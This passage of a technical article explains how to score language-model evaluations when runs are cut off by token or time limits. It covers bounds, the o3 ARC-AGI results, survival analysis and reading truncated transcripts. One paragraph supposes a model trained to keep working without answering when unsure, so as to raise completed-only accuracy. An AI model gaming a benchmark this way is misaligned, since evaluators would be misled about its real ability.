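When two models have the same number of runs, the bounds determine which ranks higher if one model's lead in correct answers is larger than the other's number of cut-off runs. Qwen3 14B has 1,309 more correct answers than Qwen2.5 14B, which has 23 cut-off runs, so Qwen3 14B would rank higher even if all 23 were counted as correct.

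Qwen3.5 9B leads Qwen3 14B by 120 correct answers, and Qwen3 14B has 130 cut-off runs. The bounds therefore overlap by ten runs, so they don't quite settle the ranking. For Qwen3 14B to catch up, at least 120 of its 130 cut-off runs would have to be right, and at most ten of the 1,350 from Qwen3.5 9B. This is very unlikely, and the weak assumption that cut-off runs would succeed no more often than completed ones rules it out. Completed-only accuracy then becomes the upper bound, so Qwen3 14B could reach at most 88.17%, while Qwen3.5 9B already has 88.21%. But such a small gap could easily be due to the particular questions in the sample. Neither the worst-case bounds nor these narrower ones include sampling error, so an evaluator who wants to rank the models in general has to add it separately.

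The usual scores rank Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma4 31B in opposite orders. Gemma leads by nine points if cut-off runs count as wrong and trails by a tenth of a point if they are left out. The bounds are consistent with either order. To match Gemma, Qwen would need at least 1,261 correct answers (93%) from its 1,350 cut-off runs. That is possible, given that it got 98% of its completed runs right, but the cut-off runs may well have been on harder problems.

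### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

In April 2025, missing responses left almost the whole range of scores possible for o3, one of the best-known models of the time. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports tests of the two new OpenAI models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. On 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, o3 scored 41% at low effort, but at higher effort some responses never came back.

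| Model and effort | Tasks returned | Accuracy on these | Missing counted wrong | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium | 93 | 57% | 53% | 60% |
| o3, high | 37 | 82% | 30% | 93% |
| o4-mini, high | 29 | 89% | 26% | 97% |

At high effort, o3 solved about 30 of the 37 tasks it returned. Counting the other 63 as wrong gives a score of about 30%, so more reasoning appears to have lowered the score by 11 points compared with low effort. Leaving them out gives 82%, twice the low-effort score. If o3 had solved all 63, it would have scored about 93%. The range from 30% to 93% includes both the low-effort and medium-effort results, so we can't rank the three settings from these results.

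ARC Prize counted the seven missing tasks at medium effort as wrong and put that result on its leaderboard. It kept the high-effort results off, saying that they covered too few tasks and were "at best" an upper bound on performance. Strictly, the data allow any score up to 93%. If o3 would have solved a share q of the missing tasks, its full score would be

0.37 × 82% + 0.63 × q.

This exceeds 82% whenever q is above 82%, so 82% is an upper bound only if the missing tasks were at least as hard for o3 as the returned ones.

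ARC Prize had two reasons to believe this. Responses that arrived early were more accurate than those that arrived late, and models using less computing power were also less likely to solve the tasks that got no response at high effort. The second observation is more useful because it concerns the missing tasks themselves, while the first has to be extended from slow responses to ones that never arrived. Both suggest that q was below 82%, but neither shows how far below. A q of only 17% would have been enough to match o3 at low effort, and 36% would have been enough to match it at medium.

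In most cases the model timed out or failed to respond, so a clean token cap did not cause the gaps. ARC Prize's later post, *Reflecting on Frontier AI Reasoning Systems*, explains that the testing software used only synchronous calls, which wait for the whole reply, and that these repeatedly timed out at higher reasoning limits. OpenAI had since added a background mode for such long jobs. Some of the 63 tasks may therefore have failed because of the connection, which is little evidence of whether o3 could solve them. Long responses were still the most likely to time out, so the missing tasks should not be treated as a random sample.

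The later post lists o3 at 60.8% and o4-mini at 58.7%, both at high effort, but doesn't give the number of tasks returned. If the new tests covered all 100 tasks and the model had not changed, o3 would have solved about 48% of the 63 tasks missing in April. Counting those tasks as wrong would then have put its score about 30 points too low, and leaving them out about 21 points too high.

### Unreached questions in exams

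Through its 2012 round, PISA counted unreached questions as wrong when scoring pupils. It ignored them when estimating how hard each question was, because counting them as wrong would have made a question near the end of a booklet look harder than the same question near the start. From 2015, it ignored unreached questions in the scores too, but used the share of questions a pupil had not reached as background information when estimating ability.

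The psychometrician Frederic Lord argued for ignoring unreached questions because a pupil who works through an exam in order has never tried them, so the blanks are not direct evidence of whether the pupil knew the answers. Other psychometricians treat the blanks as missing not at random. They model each pupil as having two traits, ability and a tendency to reach questions, and estimate how strongly the two are correlated. If slow pupils also tend to be weaker, an unfinished exam lowers the ability estimate, but by less than wrong answers would.

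PISA's separate treatment of questions and pupils also works well for AI tests. If a benchmark rates its tasks by how often models fail and counts cut-off runs as failures, it will rate long tasks as hard even when a model with more tokens could solve them easily. The incentives are similar too. A pupil who knows that blanks aren't penalized can work slowly and answer only a few questions with great care, and a developer could raise completed-only accuracy by training a model to keep working without answering whenever it was unsure.

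Lord's argument applies less well to a model that hits a cap. A pupil leaves the last questions blank because earlier ones took up the time, while the model has spent its whole budget on the task in question. A task that the evaluator never sent is closer to an unreached question. When Zhang and colleagues ran one of their preliminary tests on GPT-6 Astra, a spending limit stopped it after 293 of 360 planned requests. They excluded the 67 unsent requests but counted responses that ran out of tokens as wrong. This is reasonable, because the model had no chance to fail on a request it never received. They still declined to compare the result directly with the complete tests, because the missing requests were unevenly spread across contracts. Eight of the ten contracts had all their requests, one had five and one had none.

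### What evaluators publish

Readers can often not tell which rule produced a score. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, examined the code of 50 popular repositories for training and testing agents, and none of them reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score. By their classification, 31 dropped failures with no visible count, 11 silently absorbed serious failures into the score, and 9 logged them somewhere else. (The total is 51 because one repository has two scoring paths that work differently.)

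Repositories apply different rules to failures that look alike. AgentBoard writes a timed-out run to an error file and leaves it out of the scores, while Agent-R1 records runs that hit the length limit as complete. SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, keeps a task in the denominator if the test machine fails but removes it if the agent submits an empty repair. Masters and colleagues chose repositories that compute scores used in published research, so their counts don't describe all agent software. A research team can also publish failure counts that the code it uses doesn't display.

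Their audit also lists 37 cases in which two reporting rules give different values for a success rate, a cost or a running time. Many are unrelated to cut-off runs, and the largest gap in success rates, 24.6 points, comes from the wording of prompts. A separate comparison in the same work concerns missing answers from two agents, SWE-agent and Agentless, which used the same GPT-4o model on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent submitted no repair for 50 tasks and Agentless for four. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing repairs count as failures and by 13.3 if only submitted repairs count. Agentless would still lead if all of SWE-agent's missing repairs had been correct, because they would add at most 10 points.

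An evaluator who publishes the numbers of correct, wrong and cut-off runs lets readers calculate all three scores. These numbers are more helpful when given separately for each test. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports them this way for eight models with a limit of 32,768 tokens. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, every model hit the limit in under 1% of runs. On the harder AIME problems, Olmo-3-Think 7B hit it in 11.4% of runs. Pooling the study's five tests would give about 1.8% for that model and hide the test where the limit mattered most.

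Althoubi also reports the rate of missing answers, which differs slightly from the cut-off rate. Qwen3 8B with reasoning turned on reached the limit in 9.2% of its AIME runs but had no answer in only 7.8%, so some of the cut-off runs already contained an answer the grader could read.

The word "truncated" can also cause confusion. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) uses it for any response that breaks off before the model has finished reasoning, and separately reports how many of these reached the token limit. After one kind of further training, 41.8% of Olmo-3 7B's responses to chemistry questions were truncated, nearly all because they reached the limit. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 78.9% were truncated, but none had reached the limit. The model had stopped by itself in the middle of its reasoning, so a higher limit would not have completed any of those responses.

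## Statistics for runs that were still going

Each of those scoring rules takes into account that a run hit its limit but ignores how long it had lasted. Yet we learn more from a run that was still going at 20,000 tokens than from one stopped at 200. Survival analysis, which studies the time until an event, uses the lengths as well. Medical researchers rely on it when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. If a patient is still alive after three years, recording a death would be false, and dropping the patient would discard three years of evidence. Such an observation is called right-censored, because we know only the minimum time until the event, and the same is true of a cut-off run.

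### Ten runs under two caps

Suppose an evaluator gave some runs a cap of 2,000 tokens and others a cap of 4,000, with these results:

- Four correct answers, at 800, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,500 tokens
- Two wrong answers, at 1,200 and 3,000 tokens
- Four cut-off runs, two at 2,000 tokens and two at 4,000

The evaluator wants to know the chance of a correct answer within 4,000 tokens. The two runs stopped at 4,000 had no answer by then, so they count as not correct within that limit. Either of the two runs stopped at 2,000 could have ended correctly, ended wrongly, or kept going through the next 2,000 tokens, so the evaluator can't tell how to count them.

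Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard estimate for such data in 1958. It goes through the lengths at which runs ended and asks, at each one, what share of the runs still going ended there. If n runs are still going just before some length and d of them end at it, a run that has got that far has an estimated chance of 1 − d/n of getting further. The chance of being unfinished at length t is the product of these factors for every ending up to t:

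S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

n includes a cut-off run only until the run reaches its limit. The two runs stopped at 2,000 tokens therefore contribute to the estimate for the first 2,000 tokens but do not affect later factors.

| Tokens | What happened | Still going before | Unfinished, S | Correct, F1 | Wrong, F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Correct | 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1,000 | Correct | 9 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
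| 1,200 | Wrong | 8 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1,500 | Correct | 7 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | Two cut off | 6 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2,500 | Correct | 4 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 3,000 | Wrong | 3 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 4,000 | Two cut off | 2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The last two columns need one more idea. A hazard is the rate at which runs still going end at a given length. A correct answer and a wrong one are competing risks, because whichever comes first ends the run and rules out the other, so each has its own "cause-specific" hazard. With T the length at which a run ends and J the kind of ending (1 for correct, 2 for wrong), the hazard of kind k is

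hₖ(t) = P(T falls between t and t + ε, and J = k, given that T ≥ t) / ε

for a very small ε. *Competing risks and the clinical community* pictures the two hazards as forces that pull a patient out of a starting state and into one of two final ones. In the table, the hazard of a correct answer at 2,500 tokens is simply 1/4, since one of the four runs still going ended correctly there.

A run can end at 2,500 tokens only if it was still unfinished just before, and the probability of that was 0.60. The chance of a correct answer at that length is therefore 0.60 × 1/4 = 0.15, and adding it to the 0.30 from shorter runs gives 0.45. Statisticians call this running total the cumulative incidence, and they call the result of this calculation the Aalen–Johansen estimate. On a continuous scale, Fₖ(t) is the integral of S(u)hₖ(u) from 0 to t. The success-by-budget curve is F₁ plotted against the budget.

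Giving each run a weight of 0.1 leads to the same result. When two runs stop at 2,000, their weight is split equally among the four still going, which then carry 0.15 each. One of those four ends correctly, one ends wrongly, and two are unfinished at 4,000. So the method assumes the two stopped runs would have fared like the four that continued. With so few runs the estimate is very rough, and a different ending for one of the four would move it by 15 points.

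At 4,000 tokens, the estimated proportions are 0.45 correct, 0.25 wrong and 0.30 unfinished. Counting the cut-off runs as wrong gives 4 out of 10 correct, or 0.40. Dropping them gives 4 out of 6, or 0.67, which is impossible for these ten runs because only six would have succeeded by 4,000 tokens even if both runs stopped at 2,000 had gone on to answer correctly.

A less obvious mistake is to treat wrong answers as censored because only correct ones are of interest. The Kaplan–Meier formula then gives 9/10 × 8/9 × 6/7 × 3/4, or 0.51, for the chance of having no correct answer by 4,000, and so about 0.49 for success. It redistributes the weight of the run that answered wrongly at 1,200 to the others, as if that run could still have produced a correct answer later. Treating correct answers as censored instead gives 0.42 for the chance of a wrong answer. Together with the 0.30 for unfinished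 runs, the three "probabilities" add up to 1.20.

*Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains that some researchers read such a figure as the chance of the event in an ideal world where the other endings do not exist. Even in that world, the figure is right only if the runs that went wrong would otherwise have done as well as the rest. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* points out that nobody can test this independence, because the first event prevents the second. Independence is not very plausible for language models, since a run that ended in a wrong answer usually already contained a mistake.

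### When every run has the same cap

If all ten runs had been capped at 2,000 tokens, the evaluator would have seen three correct answers, one wrong one and six cut-offs. The Kaplan–Meier estimate at the cap would be 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 = 6/10, which is the share of runs that were cut off. The estimate for correct answers would be 3/10. With a single cap, no run is cut off earlier than another, so there is no weight to pass on and the method returns the raw proportions.

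*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) plots Kaplan–Meier curves for 84,540 episodes in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one at the end. More than 80% waited to the end. Every agent that kept waiting reached the same last step, so the height of a curve at any step is just the share of agents still waiting, and counting them would have produced the same curves. The curves are still useful for showing when agents gave in.

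Most benchmarks use one cap, so survival analysis will not improve their headline scores. It can help when similar tasks had different caps, for example because an evaluator raised the cap partway through a study. It can also help when an evaluator fits one statistical model across many tasks, so that runs on some tasks inform the estimates for others.

### A model shared across questions

Jiang and colleagues did the latter with a model called CRATER, short for Competing Risks Analysis of Token Expenditure in Reasoning. They used the mathematics runs described earlier, in which each of ten model configurations attempted 2,787 questions from the MATH benchmark ten times. Of these 278,700 runs, 9,523 (3.42%) reached the cap of 4,096 tokens. Raw counts would be enough to calculate each language model's overall success rate, but CRATER is meant to predict how likely a run on a new question is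 to be correct, wrong or unfinished at any budget up to the cap.

Its hazard for an ending of kind k, from configuration m on a question with features x, is

hₖ(s | x, m) = exp( x·βₖ + c log s + αₖₘ(s) ),

where s is the length as a fraction of the cap. In words, the logarithm of the hazard is the sum of a part for the question, a trend with length that all runs share, and a curve for the particular configuration and kind of ending. To get the features, Jiang and colleagues had a text-embedding model turn each question into 4,096 numbers. They then compressed these to ten, choosing the combinations that best separated the training questions by subject and difficulty. The weights βₖ determine how much each feature speeds up or slows down endings of kind k. The curve αₖₘ consists of straight pieces that may bend at 18 fixed lengths, and a penalty discourages bends that the data do not need.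 Jiang and colleagues set c to 1, though values from 0 to 4 predicted almost equally well because the flexible curve can make up the difference.

The model is fitted to cut-off runs as well as finished ones. A run that ended in way k at length t contributes S(t) × hₖ(t), the chance of lasting that long and then ending that way, to the likelihood. A cut-off run contributes only S at the cap, the chance of lasting that long. It therefore lowers the estimates of both hazards without counting as a wrong answer.

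To see which parts of the formula mattered, Jiang and colleagues fitted it to 1,400 of the questions and tested reduced versions on the other 1,387. The error below is an integrated Brier score, which is the squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened (0 or 1), averaged over both kinds of ending and all budgets up to the cap.

| Version | Error on new questions |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.0910 |
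| Hazards constant over length | 0.0939 |
| No question features | 0.0973 |
| Neither | 0.0996 |

Both parts help, but the full model's error is only about 9% lower than that of the version with neither. Each score also has a sampling error of about 0.002, close to the gain from letting the hazards change with length. The comparison is more reliable than those sampling errors imply, because all four versions were scored on the same questions.

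CRATER's predictions were at first much less accurate for repeated attempts. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten runs is correct, which equals 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ if each run succeeds independently with probability p. At a budget of 512 tokens, applying this formula to CRATER's predicted probabilities gave an average pass@10 of 0.901, while the observed figure was 0.514.

The formula fails because it uses the same success rate for questions whose rates differ. Suppose half the questions are solved in 80% of runs and the other half never are. The average success rate is 40%, from which the formula predicts a pass@10 of 99%, even though half the questions can't be solved at all. When Jiang and colleagues applied their beta-binomial correction, the prediction fell to 52.1%, though the correction also fixes errors in the average rate. At 256 tokens, the uncorrected prediction for a single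 run was 7.2%, compared with an observed 5.6%. For ten runs it was 40.6%, compared with an observed 10.5%. These results suggest that most of the error came from extending the prediction from one run to ten.

The corrected predictions missed the observed rates by an average of 0.9 points across six budgets and one to ten attempts. A version with constant hazards and the same correction missed by an average of 6.4 points, but it was closer at the full cap.

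Jiang and colleagues also used CRATER to choose a language model and a cap for each question before generating any text. This cost 53% less than always using the strongest model, and 96.4% of answers were correct instead of 97.3%. The prices were hypothetical and rose with a model's size. When size no longer affected the price, the saving fell to 6–12%. Most of the choices kept the full cap, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of choosing caps.

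The results may not carry over to long reasoning runs or agents. The problems all had checkable answers, nine of the ten models ran in a compressed 4-bit form, and extended reasoning was off. Runs averaged between 532 and 1,229 tokens, depending on the model. CRATER also fits less well within individual difficulty levels than it does overall. In the two models that Jiang and colleagues examined by level, correct answers came earlier than predicted on the easiest questions and later than predicted on the hardest. At the full cap, the predictions had too few wrong answers and too many unfinished runs.

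### Why the rate of correct answers falls

In all ten configurations, the hazard of a correct answer rose early in the run, since a model needs some space to work out an answer, and then fell. The fall does not show that a model's reasoning gets worse after a certain point.

The success rate among runs still going can fall even if no individual run becomes less likely to succeed, because the mix of questions changes. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. In every 100 tokens, a run still going has a 20% chance of reaching the correct answer if its question is easy and a 2% chance if it is hard. These chances never change, and for simplicity no run ends in a wrong answer. The overall rate starts at 11%. After 1,000 tokens, 11% of the easy runs are still going, compared with 82% of the hard ones, and the overall rate has fallen to 4%. After 2,000 tokens it is 2.3%, because nearly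 all the remaining runs are on hard questions.

CRATER estimates hazards for a question with average features, which removes some of this effect but not all of it, because the pass@10 results show that questions with similar predictions still differed a lot. Two runs on the same question can also differ, as when one finds a shortcut and another tries every case. The fitted curves alone therefore don't show whether a particular run's chances were falling.

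The hazard of a wrong answer followed no single pattern. In five of the configurations, including the strongest model, it eventually rose above the hazard of a correct one. Late answers from these models are therefore more likely to be wrong than right, at least for an average question. But correct answers were still arriving, so the peak of the hazard is not a good place to set the budget.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions*, apply the idea of a mix to the runs of a single prompt. They generated 100 responses to each of 1,000 chat prompts and found that the longest 1% were, on average, more than ten times the median for their prompt. They explain this by saying that a response ends at each token with some probability p, which varies between responses. The chance of lasting beyond n tokens is then the average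 of (1 − p)ⁿ over the values of p. If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, this average is 1/(n + 1). The rate at which the surviving responses end also falls as 1/(n + 1), even though p never changes within a response.

### Beyond the largest cap

None of these estimates extends past the longest observed run. In the ten-run example, 30% of runs are unfinished at 4,000 tokens, so the worst-case bounds on success with an ample budget are 45% and 75%. To narrow that range, an evaluator has to make an assumption about the unobserved part of the curve.

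Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, show how much can depend on that assumption. In their example, a coding agent has made c calls to its model without solving a task, and the budget allows one more. In what they call the late regime, every run solves the task at call c + 1. In the fast-or-never regime, a run solves it at the first call with probability p and otherwise never does. The failed run looks the same in both, but the last call should be used to continue it in the late regime and to start a fresh attempt in the fast-or-never regime. If p is 0.5, any rule based only on the failed run's record will fall at least 33 percentage points short of the best success rate in one of the two regimes.

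Repeating the task would distinguish these regimes, because some fast-or-never runs would succeed on the first call. But if the runs that miss on the first call would all succeed just after the cap, no number of runs at the same cap could distinguish this case from fast-or-never.

A cure model builds in the possibility that some runs would never succeed. The name comes from medicine, where it describes patients who will never relapse because the treatment has cured them. If π is the share of runs that would never succeed, then

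F1(B) = (1 − π) × G(B),

where G(B) is the share of the eventually successful runs that have succeeded by budget B. G rises to 1 as the budget grows, so the curve levels off at 1 − π. The share π includes runs that end in a wrong answer as well as those that would go in circles forever. In the ten-run example, it could be anywhere from 25% to 55%.

An estimate of π is more credible if the curve stays flat for a long stretch before the cap while many runs are still going. Here the last correct answer came at 2,500 tokens, and the flat stretch after it is based on three runs.

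A run that has made no progress for a very long time may still succeed. In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2000), Gomes, Selman and colleagues ran a randomized search program 10,000 times on one school timetabling problem. They measured the length of each run in backtracks, the number of times the program had to undo a choice. The program found a valid timetable within 1,000 backtracks in 80% of runs, but in 5% it had found none after 1,000,000. All of these unfinished runs, which an evaluator could easily take for hopeless, would have succeeded eventually, because the problem has a solution and the program never searches the same part of the problem twice.

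Such run times have a heavy tail. The chance that a run lasts longer than t falls as a power of t,

P(T > t) ≈ C × t^(−α),

instead of exponentially, as it does for most textbook distributions. Gomes and colleagues had stopped their longest runs at a million backtracks, so they adapted the standard estimator of α to allow for the missing lengths. For the timetabling problem they got about 0.22. At that value, halving the share of unfinished runs takes about 24 times the budget. When α is below 1, the average run time is infinite, and the average in a sample keeps jumping as more runs come in. (A real search has a limit, since the program eventually runs out of combinations, but it is usually far out of reach.)

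The likely cause is an unlucky early choice that leaves the program searching a vast number of combinations that contain no solution. Restarting is a remedy that takes little computation. If a fresh run has an 80% chance of success within 1,000 backtracks, the chance that five in a row fail is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. The tail also depends on the search method. A different kind of search program showed no heavy tail on a delivery-planning problem where the backtracking program had one.

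Researchers disagree about which distribution fits the lengths of language models' responses. Zheng and colleagues found that a heavy-tailed distribution fitted the response lengths for 93% of their chat prompts, while the gamma distribution, whose tail shrinks exponentially, fitted only 32%. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that gamma curves closely match the lengths of two small models' solutions to mathematics problems. A third model's lengths had two peaks, which no single gamma curve could fit. Both findings may be right, since the tasks and models differ.

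The choice of distribution makes little difference below the cap but a large difference beyond it. Suppose 10% of runs are unfinished at 4,000 tokens. With an exponential distribution, 1% would be unfinished at 8,000 and practically none at 40,000. With a power law and an α of 1, 5% would be unfinished at 8,000 and 1% at 40,000. Any forecast for a larger budget therefore depends on which distribution is assumed. Even with the right distribution, the forecast would give only the share of runs that finish, and some of those would finish with a wrong answer.

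Whether to restart a language model depends on why its hazard falls. If it falls because the remaining questions are hard, a fresh run faces the same hard question and gains nothing. If the model has made an unlucky start, as in the timetabling search, a fresh run may well do better. Jain and Vedam write the comparison in terms of hazards. With r calls left after call t, a run that continues succeeds with probability

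1 − (1 − λₜ₊₁) × … × (1 − λₜ₊ᵣ),

where λᵤ is the chance of success at call u for a run that has not succeeded before. A fresh run succeeds with probability F(r), its chance of success within r calls, so restarting is better when F(r) is larger.

Their data on real agents are inconclusive. They analysed 130 runs of two models on 19 software issues. Restarting after 16 calls seemed to help one model by 2.3 points, but the whole gain came from a single failed run. Restarting hurt the other model by 42.3 points. When they compared continuing with restarting on each issue and at several stages of the run, none of the 103 comparisons was statistically conclusive.

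### When the stop depends on the run

The Kaplan–Meier and Aalen–Johansen estimates also assume that the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to how it would have ended. For agents, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) state the condition in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* as follows: for a given task, when the evaluator would stop the run must be independent of when the outcome would have been settled. A fixed cap on steps or computing power meets this condition, but monitoring software violates it if it ends runs because they look likely to fail.

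Suppose a monitor, rather than a token cap, ended the two runs at 2,000 tokens because the agent kept repeating the same command. The standard calculation still assumes they would have done as well as the four that continued. If both would have failed, the success rate by 4,000 tokens is 0.40. If both were about to succeed, it is 0.60. The calculation gives 0.45 in either case, with no sign of a problem.

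Fixed caps can cause a similar error if they depend on the task. Suppose the evaluator gave easy tasks 2,000 tokens and hard ones 4,000. All the runs observed after 2,000 tokens are on hard tasks, so they are a poor guide to how the two runs on easy tasks would have gone. Analysing the two groups separately avoids the error. But each group then has a single cap, so the estimates are raw proportions again, and the evaluator learns nothing about easy tasks beyond 2,000 tokens. Unequal caps are most useful when the evaluator assigns them at random among similar tasks.

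When a limit on clock time cuts off a run, the cause of the delay may or may not be related to how the run would have ended. A delay at a busy provider is probably unrelated, but one caused by a huge computation that the agent started may well be related.

When a monitor decides to stop a run based only on the transcript, an evaluator with the same transcript learns nothing more from the stop. The chance of success from that point on is then what matters, and Raghu and colleagues define it as the share of successes an evaluator would get by continuing many times from there. When nobody has estimated this chance, they set it to zero and describe this as a pessimistic approximation, much like counting the run as wrong.

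Evaluators can also avoid the problem by choosing at random which runs to observe. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) uses this approach to predict how many steps an agent will need. Tasks arrive one at a time, and before each one the paper's method, PROBE, sets an upper bound on the steps to success. The bound should be high enough in, say, 90% of tasks, but not so high that it is useless. Checking every bound would cost too much, so PROBE chooses a probability π for each task. It runs the agent up to the bound with that probability and otherwise does not run it.

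Because PROBE sets π itself, it can correct for the tasks it skipped. It counts each run that reaches the bound without succeeding as 1/π misses. If π is 1/4, one observed miss counts as four, because three others would typically have gone unseen. On average, this gives the true miss rate, provided the random choice is independent of the outcome and every task has some minimum chance of being run. PROBE raises later bounds when there are too many misses and lowers them when there are too few.

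The weighted count is correct on average but varies widely, because a single observed miss can carry a large weight. PROBE reduces this variation with a second model that estimates the chance of a miss. It uses this estimate for the tasks it skips and makes an offsetting correction for the tasks it runs, so errors in the estimate cancel on average.

Lotan and colleagues tested the method on logs of an agent working on software issues, with a budget averaging 15 steps per task. They aimed for bounds that would hold in 90% of tasks.

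| Method | Bound held | Average bound |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with no correction | 81.7% | 80 steps |
| Simpler weighted correction | 97.4% | 258 steps |
| PROBE | 89.5% | 113 steps |

PROBE came closest to the target, with bounds less than half as long as those of the simpler correction. Its guarantee applies to the average over the whole stream of tasks, so the bounds could be consistently too low for one kind of task and too high for another.

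The software experiment is also easier than the problem the method is meant to solve. Lotan and colleagues predicted the number of entries in each log, regardless of whether the agent had fixed the issue, and removed the logs with more than 300 entries. Every remaining run had a known, finite length. In actual use, the agent may never solve some tasks, so the number of steps to success is infinite for those tasks. If an agent would never solve 20% of its tasks, no finite upper bound can hold for 90% of them.

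## What a partial transcript reveals

The statistics of censored data treat two runs stopped at the same length alike, but their transcripts, which record the model's messages, tool calls and tool results, may be very different. The UK AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 cybersecurity tasks, in which an agent has to find a hidden string called a flag. An attempt ended only when the agent submitted the right flag, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens, so every failure was a cut-off run. About 30% of one model's attempts ran to roughly 800 messages, and in these attempts 95% of the model's messages were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". A larger budget would probably have produced more refusals, and the institute concluded that it could not comment on whether the model could solve those tasks.

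*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators can't trust a score until they have examined how the agents behaved. In the paper's case study of an airline customer service test, errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led evaluators to understate by nearly 50% how often agents succeed in five out of five attempts. The paper accepts that log analysis also produces errors, but defends it as a source of information that outcomes can't provide, at far lower cost than further runs. This defense is weaker for cut-off runs, because another run with a larger budget can settle questions that a reader of the transcript can only guess at.

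What the reader has to guess is what the model would have done next. It helps to distinguish four conditions.

| Condition | Signs in the transcript | Likely effect of a larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | Each stretch settles something that later work uses | Often an answer |
| Search without progress | New approaches keep starting, and earlier failures don't narrow the choice | Hard to say |
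| Loop | The same text, command or argument keeps coming back | Little, unless something breaks the loop |
| Early error | Later steps depend on a false result that the model never rechecks | A wrong answer, unless the model goes back |

A run can pass from one condition to another, and all of the signs can mislead.

### Running out of room or stopping early

A transcript can break off in the middle of the reasoning because the response reached the token limit (overflow) or because the model stopped early. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* reports both in one version of Olmo-3 7B. The model left 41.8% of its chemistry responses incomplete, nearly all because of overflow. On school mathematics it left 55.1% incomplete, but overflow accounted for only 0.4 of those percentage points. A larger token budget might therefore help the model in chemistry but hardly at all in mathematics.

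Even the runs that hit the limit of about 32,000 tokens may not have been close to an answer, because the model always chose the most probable next token, and reasoning models often loop under that setting.

### Progress and search

In the prime-factor problem described earlier, the run still testing 43 when it reached its cap was making steady progress, since each prime it ruled out left one fewer to test. Other runs only appear to make progress. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked models to count identical items in a sequence and classified 697 reasoning traces from failed attempts. In 434 of them, the visible reasoning did not lead to the number returned. One model, given 37 items, described checking its count of 36 multiple times but showed no counting.

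A run that appears to be failing can also end in a correct answer. Another model abandoned its tally at 93, wrote that it had no precise way to verify the number, and answered 198, which was correct. If a cap had stopped it when it abandoned the tally, the run would have looked like a failure.

Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, took partial solutions to problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics contest, and measured how often continuations from each point were correct. This success rate generally rose during runs that ended correctly, though some rise is inevitable because the last points come just before a correct answer. In unsuccessful runs it stayed low and fluctuated. When a model corrected itself, the rate sometimes fell and sometimes jumped, so a run that was unlikely to succeed when it was cut off may have been one correction away from a good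 chance of success.

Wolf and colleagues also prove that the number of attempts a search needs depends on which wrong steps the AI model can identify. In their mathematical model, a solution has up to n steps. After each failed attempt, the AI model marks one step as wrong and becomes less likely to repeat it. If it can often identify the earliest wrong step, the number of attempts it needs grows only polynomially with n. If it marks only steps in the second half, and wrong paths in the first half keep branching, its chance of choosing the right first step doesn't improve for 2^(n/2) attempts, which is about a million for 40 steps. This is because rejecting an early step also rules out everything that could follow it, while rejecting a late step rules out only a few endings.

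Real models fit these assumptions only loosely, but the result suggests checking whether a model that abandons an approach identifies which of its own assumptions failed and stops relying on it. Switching approaches is not a bad sign in itself. In failed attempts that the UK AI Security Institute read, the newest model from one of the two developers went back and forth between approaches, yet it solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts.

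### Loops

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) count a response as looping if it contains the same sequence of 30 tokens at least 20 times. They gave AIME problems to open reasoning models and collected 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses the next token, and at zero it always chooses the most probable one.

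All the models looped at low temperatures, and within a family the smaller ones looped more. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of responses, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. OpenThinker3 1.5B, a "student" model trained on responses from QwQ-32B, looped in 30%, compared with 4% for its teacher. At temperature zero, the student looped in 51% of responses to the harder problems and 13% to the easier ones. Higher temperatures removed most of the looping, but the students still wrote much longer responses than their teacher.

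A student model that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues point to imperfect learning as a key cause of loops. They propose two mechanisms. For the first, suppose the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact the other 30%. A student that can't distinguish the correct step from four alternatives spreads the 70% evenly across all five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact is now the most probable choice, so at temperature zero the student makes it every time. In the second mechanism, the student has several good options but slightly and mistakenly favours one. When a similar choice comes up again, it tends to pick the same option. In both cases, each repetition also raises the probability the model assigns to repeating the text. Pipis and colleagues demonstrated both mechanisms in small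 models trained to find paths through a graph, so the evidence that they explain loops in larger models is less direct.

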